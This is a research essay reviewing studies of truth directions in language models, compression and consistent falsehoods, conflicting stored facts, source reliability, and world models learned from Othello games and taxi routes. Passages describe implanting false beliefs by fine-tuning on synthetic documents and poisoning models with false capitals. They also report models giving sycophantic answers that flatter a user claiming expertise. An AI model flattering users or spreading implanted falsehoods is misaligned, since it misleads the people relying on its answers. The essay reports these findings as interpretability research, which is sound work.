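The small transformer was meant to help explain a finding about much larger models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activations at the end of each one. These activations are a list of thousands of numbers, so each statement becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in this space that separates true statements from false ones. To find one, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

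The probes were not just measuring how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false. The wording of the statements doesn't explain the result either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. The classifier scored 0.50, no better than guessing, whereas probes on the activations of two LLaMA-2 models had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

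Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations of false statements along a truth direction. In one model this closed 85% of the gap between its verdicts on false and true statements. They acknowledged that their statements were too simple for them to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Why recognising truth would help to predict text

Predictive training doesn't label statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ask why it should still produce a truth direction. They propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Someone who has just called the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a network that recognises the first claim as false can better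 predict the second. The hypothesis is similar to, but simpler than, Joshi and colleagues' proposal that models learn truthful and untruthful personas.

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of what they describe as news articles, in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was a fact. The annotators were certain about 71,274 mentions and judged 2.09% of those false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair would be false 0.0209², or 0.044%, of the time. Within a single article, both were false in 0.09% of pairs, about twice as often.

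But "certainly false" has a special meaning in this collection. Annotators for *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) judged each event from the text alone and labeled it certainly false if, according to the text, it did not happen. In one example, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. The stop is a certainly false event, yet the sentence about it may be true. So the figures show that events that didn't happen cluster together, not that false assertions do. The articles are also unlikely to contain many false assertions, since they come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the underlying collection. The hypothesis is still plausible, because false claims do cluster in places like conspiracy forums, but these statistics give it little support.

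### What one bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues invented a simple language to see what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Each text has four tokens, which are a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Each subject has one right attribute. A text is true with probability *p*, in which case both attributes are right. Otherwise it is false, and both attributes are random. A single bit of information, whether the text is true, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen.

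The value of that bit can be worked out exactly. Suppose there are *n* possible attributes, with *n* large, and the network has memorised the right one for every subject. It now has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first half of the text, it does best by giving the right attribute a probability of about *p* and spreading the remaining 1 − *p* evenly over all the others. Its average loss is then

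−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/n) = H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂ n,

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

But the network can do better by checking the first attribute. If that attribute is right, the text is almost certainly true, because a random attribute is right only once in *n* times. The network can then predict the last token with nearly zero loss. If the first attribute is wrong, the last token is random and the loss is log₂ n bits. The average loss is now (1 − p) log₂ n, which is H₂(p) bits lower than without the check.

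The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when *p* is 0.8 and only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99. At 0.99, most of the saving comes from the rare false texts. Checking saves 6.6 bits on each false text, because the network no longer assigns a high probability to the right answer, and about 0.014 bits on each true one.

### How a single layer computes the bit

A transformer builds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and its attention layers add information from earlier tokens to that vector. Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a one-layer version in which attention averages over the tokens so far. Every subject and attribute has its own coordinates in the vector, so a person can see what the layer has added.

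After training, the token "capital of France" puts a negative number in its own subject coordinate and a positive number in the output coordinate for "Paris", which is how the layer recalls the fact. The token "Paris" does the reverse, putting a positive number in the coordinate for "capital of France" and a negative one in the output coordinate for "Paris". When the two tokens appear together, their contributions cancel. If "Rome" appears instead of "Paris", nothing cancels, and the vector is left with nonzero numbers in the coordinates for the capital of France, the capital of Italy, Paris and Rome.

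In symbols, let g(x) be the right attribute for subject *x*, and g⁻¹(y) the subject for which *y* is right. Write e for the subject coordinates and u for the output coordinates. The two tokens together contribute

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y),

where all four coefficients are positive. When y = g(x), the first two terms pull against each other, and so do the last two. The squared length of the sum is then smaller than for a wrong attribute by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. If all the coefficients are 1, the squared length is 0 for a right attribute and 4 for a wrong one.

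The layer then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. Transformers do this routinely to keep the numbers in a manageable range, but here it turns a difference in length into a difference in confidence. At the second subject, "nationality of Churchill", the vector contains a push towards "British". If the first half was true, the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length leaves a stronger push and the network gives "British" a higher probability.

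If the first half was false, the push towards "British" is weaker. The first subject's push towards "Paris" also remains, because no "Paris" token appeared to cancel it, and the two pushes are equally strong. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with this pattern of weights, the right answer scores higher than every other answer after a true first half and ties for first place after a false one.

Normalisation also creates the truth direction. Before it, the true texts sit near the centre of a cloud of false ones, and no flat boundary can separate them. But each vector also contains a 1 that marks the token's position. Suppose all the coefficients equal 1 and the other position terms cancel. Then the vector at the first attribute has a squared length of 2 for a true text and 3 for a false one. The token itself and the position marker each contribute 1. The leftovers contribute 0 for a true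 text and 1 for a false one, because attention averages over two tokens, which quarters their squared length of 0 or 4. Dividing by the length turns the position marker into 1/√2 (0.71) for a true text and 1/√3 (0.58) for a false one, so a single cut-off between those values separates true texts from false ones whatever the subject.

### Facts first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then let training adjust every part of the network, including its attention. They used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and made 99% of the texts true. The network learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and gave the right attribute a probability of nearly 1, even in false texts, where a different attribute almost always followed. A truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began giving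 the right attribute a lower probability in false texts.

This order fits how much each step reduces the loss. With 512 attributes, a network that has learned none of the facts has a loss of 9 bits on the last token. Memorising the facts reduces that to 0.17 bits, and checking the first attribute reduces it to 0.09.

The truth direction appeared later when more of the texts were true. It still appeared when 99.9% of them were true, but not when all of them were. The formula predicts this, since H₂(1) is zero. The simplified network with fixed attention developed a truth direction even from true texts alone, because averaging mixes in the first half of the text whether or not it helps. A network that can adjust its attention learns to attend only to the current subject, so in this setting it needs some false texts to develop a truth direction.

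### From four tokens to ordinary sentences

The next experiment used English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple claims, such as where people were born and what languages they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. They trained small transformers with the standard components, again with 99% of the pairs true. The networks memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later, and they gave the right attribute a lower probability after a false sentence.

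This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the invented language. But the researchers built the co-occurrence into the pairs, and each network learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. So the experiment can't show whether a network would develop a single truth direction for both birthplaces and languages.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on ordinary text, in which nobody had arranged the true and false statements. They gave it sentences about the languages people speak and had it predict the last word. It gave the right answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

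Even if the model is only imitating a pattern by predicting a third wrong language after two wrong ones, it needs stored facts about which languages would have been right to recognise that pattern.

They also tried to reverse the effect by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference at one of the model's 32 layers. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. Evidently the right answer was still available to the model when its output favoured another. Ravfogel and colleagues think a real language model such as Llama is unlikely to use the same cancelling trick, and they present the small network as a proof of concept.

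### One store of facts, asserted conditionally

In these experiments "true" means only that an attribute is the one most often paired with its subject in training, so the truth direction tracks agreement with the majority of the texts. If most of them gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would memorise Sydney and classify "Canberra" as false.

With that reservation, the small network is a good example of what the argument about prediction leads us to expect. It contains one list of facts and uses it in every context. After a falsehood, it predicts those facts with less confidence, but it still contains them, and it needed them to detect the falsehood.

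However, the design makes a single list almost inevitable. The unreliable author in these texts picks attributes at random, so the network cannot memorise that author's opinions. Suppose instead that the unreliable author always gave Marseille as the capital of France, and had an equally fixed wrong answer for every other subject. A second list would then save 9 bits on each false text. With 1% of texts false, that averages 0.09 bits per text, slightly more than the truth bit saved. A network with enough capacity could therefore lower its loss by learning both lists. Real falsehoods are often consistent in this way. For example, people who believe the Earth is flat agree with one another about its shape.

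The four-token language need not be about facts. The subject could be a moral dilemma and the attribute the verdict that most authors give. The network would store the majority verdicts and give them less weight after an author departed from one. So the experiment shows how training can unify whatever most authors agree on, whether fact or value, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about shared answers.

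### Topics and kinds of truth

The evidence is mixed on whether a large model has one truth direction for everything or a separate one for each topic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on several question-answering datasets, using three chat models. Most pairs of probes pointed in "near-orthogonal" directions, and a probe worked on another dataset only when its direction was fairly well aligned with that of the probe trained on that dataset. The paper concludes that there is no universal geometry of truth. However, it counts any two directions more than 60 degrees apart as near-orthogonal, which is a loose standard.

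In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that two probes can differ even when a common direction exists, because each may also pick up features specific to its own training data. They tested five kinds of truth, mainly in the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical statements. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others.

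The ethical examples describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as giving a jury correct information. If a probe for facts also separates the right examples from the wrong ones, the model may represent widely shared moral judgements in a similar way to widely shared beliefs. But this was a chat model, and developers train chat models to be both accurate and well behaved, so the link between facts and ethics may not come from predictive training.

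The same probes almost entirely failed on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. The probes scored about 0.55 on a measure of how often they rank a true statement above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is consistently backwards. But a single probe trained on all the data together worked on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all topics to those that work on only one.

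Some of the failure came from chat training. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please the user in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Measurements on chat models may therefore understate how unified a base model's representation of truth is.

A general direction may also be more useful for observing a model than for changing its behavior. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, most topic-specific directions slightly increased its preference for right answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. This is compatible with steering having worked in the experiment on languages, because the direction there came from the same kind of statements as the test.

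### Negation and counting

Negation has been a problem for truth probes from the start. A probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" can learn to detect that Paris and France belong together, and then misclassify "The city of Paris is not in France". The cancelling trick in the small network would fail in the same way, because it detects only whether a subject and an attribute match.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements but got nearly all negated ones wrong. By the middle layers, the probes handled both. It seems that the early layers register whether the city and the country match, and that later layers combine this with the word "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025)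 proposes that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to statements that require working something out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities, although the model needed no new facts about where cities are. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

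The wording of the prompt also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement gave a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But with such instructions, probes trained on arithmetic generalised better to simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested only small chat models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and looked only for linear directions at the final token. Within those limits, their results suggest that the models have a fairly unified signal for facts they can recall and a much weaker one for conclusions they have to compute.

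### Roles and long conversations

The most important test for the argument about prediction is whether a truth direction stays the same when the speaker changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. They appended a yes/no question and an answer to a conversation, and measured whether the answer fell on the "factual" side of a direction. They had chosen a direction that still worked after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and every answer should be reversed.

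That precaution was not enough. In one conversation, the model's side of the dialogue describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, in some religious traditions) and ends with the model calling itself a god. As it went on, false answers about these subjects moved to the factual side and true ones to the other, while answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, mostly kept their places. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

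That conversation was an existing script, which Lampinen and colleagues replayed as though the model had written it. A conversation the model did take part in, about whether it was conscious, had a similar effect to a scripted one on the same subject. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations swung back and forth with each change of speaker. They shifted much less after scripted conversations in which the model's reply was a science-fiction story the user had asked for.

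This goes further than the four-token experiments, where a falsehood stayed on the false side of the truth direction and the network only became less confident about what came next. In Gemma, the direction seems to track what the current speaker would consider true, at least on the subject under discussion. Anyone who uses a truth direction to find out what a model believes therefore needs to check whether it measures the model's beliefs or the speaker's.

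Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role play, not as a change in what the model has learned. The debate supports this interpretation, since a model that had lost the sceptic's view while writing the believer's turn could hardly recover it in the next one. The stable answers about general facts also fit, because most people who believe in chakras also know that sound can't cross a vacuum. A model that predicts such a speaker well should change its answers about chakras but not about physics.

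## Models trained on right and wrong answers to the same problems

The unreliable author in the four-token language made random errors, but real falsehoods are often consistent with one another. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two cases by training small transformers from scratch on maths problems with both right and wrong solutions. In some training sets the mistakes were random, and in others they all followed a false rule. The latest version of the paper, retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measures the results differently and withdraws several of the original claims.

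### Random slips and false rules

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems. Each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15.

A random error changes one step in some plausible way. The answer might become 2x + 11, and the next problem will go wrong somewhere else. Under a false rule, all problems of one type go wrong in the same way. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so a(b + c) becomes ab + c. The bracket then expands to 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5. Anyone who knows the false rule can predict the exact wrong answer to a new problem, which is impossible with random errors.

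### Counting every wrong answer

The obvious test compares the probability a model assigns to the right answer with the probability it assigns to one wrong answer. In the first version of the paper, the right answer was more probable in 83% of these comparisons when half the training solutions contained random errors, but in only about 50% when the errors followed a false rule.

Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong answer is misleading when errors take many forms. Suppose half the training answers are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any wrong one, even though the model has no preference for being right. If the errors all follow one false rule, the single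 wrong answer also gets 50%, and the two are equally likely.

The latest version therefore counts all the wrong answers together:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)),

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. When half the solutions are right, copying the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

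This corrected share works only when someone can list every possible error, which is rarely practical in ordinary prose. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs in which any of about 2,800 other names could replace one name. A model that had never seen a replacement gave the right name only 5.6% of the total.

### What the models favoured

Models with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59.0% of the probability when the wrong answers were random errors. Comparing the right answer with only a single wrong answer would have given 77.6%. When the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule, the right answer received 48.8%. On a second corpus, in which each problem appears with only one solution, the right answer received 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the consistent false rule.

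Smaller models showed no preference for right answers on the main corpus. Against random errors, the share was 44.1% at 26 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 18.6% at 3.5 million. A model that can't do the algebra will also spread its probability over wrong answers, so these low figures don't mean that small models favour falsehood. As a check, Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no errors. The 3.5-million-parameter model still gave 36% of the total to wrong answers, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 0.3%. On the second corpus, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred right answers.

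Krestnikov then trained larger models with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested them on problems not in the training data. The table gives the right answer's corrected share as a percentage.

| Wrong answers in training | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
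| Chosen by a digit in the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

In the last row, the wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determines which entry is added. For instance, if the entry for 7 is 3, the wrong answer to 47 × 6 is 285 instead of 282. A model can learn this table and so predict the wrong answer.

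Krestnikov also made the choice of error harder to learn. When it depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, the share rose to between 48% and 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in a way that no model learned, the share was between 53% and 56%, similar to the result with random errors. So the share depended on whether the model could learn to predict the error, even when the choice followed a fixed rule.

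The architecture may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 scored 51.2% against random errors, which is hardly distinguishable from no preference.

### Reading the figures below 50%

At 474 million parameters, the model still favored the right answer over the particular wrong answer that the corpus used, giving it about 65% of their combined probability. The last row of the table therefore doesn't show that a model stops favoring the right answer once it can predict the errors. The right answer's share of the total probability was 43.4%, which implies that roughly 23% went to the expected wrong answer and the remaining third to other wrong answers. The model had apparently only partly learned which wrong answers the corpus used.

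Krestnikov gives two possible explanations for the low figures and doesn't choose between them. The models may have shifted towards the false system, or they may just have become less confident of the right answer. The stored results don't show which is right, and the weights no longer exist. The training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

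A perfect predictor would match the frequencies and score 50% in every row. The scores a few points above 50% with random errors therefore seem to be a by-product of imperfect learning. One set of correct rules is presumably easier to learn than how to spread probability over many errors. Training for the larger models covered the equivalent of only 44% of their corpus, and it isn't clear whether longer training would remove the preference for correct answers.

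### More errors than right answers

When the errors follow one rule, frequency determines which answer the models usually favour. The smallest models gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the data followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. The 72% does not mean that the models exaggerated the majority, because a model that gave the false answer a probability of exactly 60% every time would favour it in every pair.

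Random errors don't displace right answers as easily. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. Copying those frequencies would give the right answer a share of 50%, 33.3% and 20%. Its actual share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, so it exceeded its frequency in the corpus even when errors outnumbered it four to one.

The models' own solutions support the same conclusion. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems correctly, compared with 35.5% for models trained with false rules. However, a model writes out its most probable answer, and the right answer can be the most probable only because the remaining probability is divided among different wrong answers.

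### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version claimed that the preference for right answers grows with the complexity of the false system. Its main evidence was an experiment in which up to ten false rules applied to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the right answer's success in pairs climbed from 47% to 88%. But the corrected share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The extra rules had only divided the probability of being wrong among more answers. (These were the smallest models, whose corrected shares are the least reliable, so the fall itself may mean little.)

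Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that consistent errors do better than chance. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which raised their probability, and the difference largely disappeared among solutions of equal length. The third withdrawn claim was that models of every size prefer the right answer.

A consistent false rule usually does about as well as the truth, but there is one exception. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov varied how many stored numbers the false rule used. The simplest rule, with one stored number, did worse than the truth in models of every size. The right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in the smaller models. It isn't clear what was different about this rule, so we can't conclude that every consistent false rule will do as well as the truth.

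### Minimum description length

Krestnikov started from minimum description length, an idea the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s. By this standard, the best theory of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description, counting both the theory and whatever it leaves unexplained. The earlier example with a shared list of answers counted description length in the same way.

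For a corpus with right and wrong solutions, the length of the description is

L(right rules) + L(wrong rules) + L(which solutions are wrong) + L(remaining details).

In an example with invented numbers, half of 10,000 solutions are wrong, and the right rules take 1,000 bits to write down. Marking each solution as right or wrong takes one bit, or 10,000 bits for all of them. If a single false rule produces all the wrong answers and also takes 1,000 bits, the total is 12,000 bits, because the right rules and the false rule then determine every answer. If each wrong answer is instead a random choice among 16 possibilities, it takes four bits to record, so the 5,000 wrong answers take 20,000 bits and the total is 31,000.

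A ten-entry table specifying which of the 16 errors will appear would replace those 20,000 bits with 40, plus a short instruction for using the table. A model therefore needs few bits to store a false system that it can learn.

The calculation shows how long a description each kind of error needs. It doesn't imply that a learner will favour the truth, because even the shortest description of the data has to reproduce the wrong solutions as often as they occur. A preference for right answers requires the further assumption that a limited learner will first master what can be described briefly and will learn the rest poorly.

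Krestnikov now treats description length as the motivation for the experiments, not as a result. The prediction that a consistent rule would stay level with the truth held up, apart from the one exception. The prediction about random errors held up only in part, and the one that several false rules would do worse than one failed. Measuring compressibility directly with an ordinary file-compression program also gave no clear support. Conditions in which the wrong solutions compressed less well than the right ones did show a stronger preference in pairs, but splitting probability among wrong answers inflated several of those figures.

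### What this means for beliefs

Predictive training seems to discourage errors that a model can't predict, rather than falsehood in general. This counts against the claim that training on text from a shared world will unify a model's beliefs. A false doctrine with settled answers takes little more capacity to store than one extra set of rules, and a model can keep it alongside the truth for as long as people go on writing it down. Beliefs can then stay a mixture, as goals are thought to.

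The finding also holds outside mathematics. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had their names, places and dates swapped according to one fixed scheme. The models preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

The best reply is that falsehoods about the real world have to fit with many other facts. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat needs one explanation for time zones and another for lunar eclipses. Krestnikov tested something similar by adding steps that checked the results of a false rule against a different kind of problem. The right answer then won 71% of pairs in the smallest models and 61% at 86 million parameters. This gives the argument some support, but pairwise results elsewhere in the paper turned out to be inflated, and the corrected share was never calculated for this experiment.

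### Conflicting facts inside one model

A model that splits evenly between two answers could have one undecided belief or two stored beliefs that conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) examined the insides of models to distinguish these cases. They further trained four language models to predict the text of biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as where the person went to university.

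Pham and colleagues estimated what GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, would have predicted at each layer. Its predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40, whether or not the training text contained conflicting biographies. After that, the predictions grew more certain still in a model trained on a single version of each life, but became uncertain again in one trained on both versions. The other three models behaved similarly. The researchers found no component that settles conflicts in general, and tentatively suggest that separate circuits store the competing facts.

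*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) argues that one should expect this. Predictive training raises the probability of every answer that appears in the text, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to compare the answers and choose one.

A model can also express rival beliefs in different tasks. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one 96% to 100% of the time. In a guessing game, the models answered seven yes/no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities. A fixed procedure then used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities, and it picked the false one only 3% to 21% of the time.

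The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since the direct one records only which capital ranks higher, not by how much. In the game, false training lowered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's rate of correct picks from 88% to 62%, but picks of the false capital rose by only ten points. The rest of the lost picks went to other cities. A model that answers some questions as though the capital were Paris and others as though it were Berlin fails fairly directly at epistemic coherence, and the procedure can then end up choosing Madrid, which the model wouldn't have named under either belief.

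The form of the training text may explain why the false capitals had so little effect in the game. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, that all supported one false claim. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing software for an oven. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less elsewhere.

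They also found that training instilled a false claim more effectively when the documents agreed with one another and stated it plainly, which fits Krestnikov's result. Claims that contradicted basic science remained fragile. For example, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems but identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

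### Learning which sources to trust

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing indicates whether a right or a wrong solution will follow. With ordinary text, a model might learn which writers to trust and so form a single picture of the world. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Joshi and colleagues, suggests that a model could learn truthful sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, as a group because they resemble one another in style and belief.

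Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past accuracy affects what a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter base model on statements of who each alias stood for and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the answers (for example, if a statement said an alias stood for Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), while statements with the second tag did not.

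In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers. It learned more from statements with the tag that had been reliable. The effect was small, and the researchers first noticed it in models with 1 billion parameters. Oddly, when they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes the main effect to the model inferring that a source is reliable because its statements would explain other text.

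But a source counts as reliable here if it agrees with the rest of the training text, and the majority view in that text can be wrong, as with the small network's truth direction.

Slocum and colleagues found no effect of this kind when they attributed their false claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. The results need not conflict, because the model could learn from the tags' track record in the training text. The institutions were only names added to documents that all made the same claim.

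Information about sources makes predictive training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each document's web address needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without addresses. Broad quality scores didn't help, although *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that finer-grained scores do. The benefit doesn't prove that models learn which sources to trust, because addresses may help simply by grouping similar documents, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out.

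Finished models also don't use sources dependably when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favored the more reliable of two sources, and Llama models tended to accept whichever came first. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that 13 open-weight models generally favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed the preference.

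## Models trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Storing conflicting answers could have helped Krestnikov's models predict their training data, because many of the solutions in it were wrong. It wouldn't help a model trained on records of taxi routes or planetary orbits, because every example is true of the same world. Researchers also know that world exactly, so if accurate prediction needs one consistent model of the world, they should find it most easily in models trained on these records.

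### Board positions and hidden states

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games. Each game was only a list of squares and did not show the board, yet the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Probes on its activations misclassified the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe classified one disc as the other colour, the predicted moves changed to match the new board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later recovered the board layout from seven language models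 trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.

In Othello the moves determine the board, but *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied sources whose state a reader can only infer. One example repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. If someone starts reading at an unknown point and the first two digits are "01", the next must be the random one. If they are "10", the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next digit is 0 is one half in both cases. However, the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", whereas following "10" it is 1 three times out of four. An ideal observer therefore distinguishes the two cases.

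Transformers trained on sources like this do the same. A linear map from their activations recovered the ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states. For one source, distances between activations matched distances between those probabilities with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next-digit forecast with an R² of only 0.31. So training to predict the next digit taught the network distinctions that predicting that digit alone doesn't require. The hidden state could be the author's identity, as in Kang and colleagues' mixture, rather than a fact about the world.

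### Taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, another used simulated traffic to vary the routes, and the third contained 91 million random walks.

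The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were possible turns, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid for pairs of start and destination they had not seen. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

The researchers then drew the street map that the routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and placed them on the real intersections. Where a route followed real streets, they drew those streets. Where it took a turn that doesn't exist, they added a street in that direction to the nearby intersection that let the rest of the route continue longest. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

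About a fifth of that model's routes were invalid in this test. When the researchers added random errors to the same share of correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So random errors don't explain the impossible streets, although errors that cluster in particular situations still might.

Another test, closer to epistemic coherence, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The random-walk model passed in 50% of the situations tested, and the other two in 10% and 5%. The test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations includes a turn that the model gives a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. Lowering the cut-off to one in a million raised the random-walk model's score to 99%, but the model then also accepted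 many continuations that the street map rules out.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with possible turns chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
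| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Models trained on Othello differed in the same way. When 10% of the moves were replaced at random, a model trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while one trained on championship games completed 5%.

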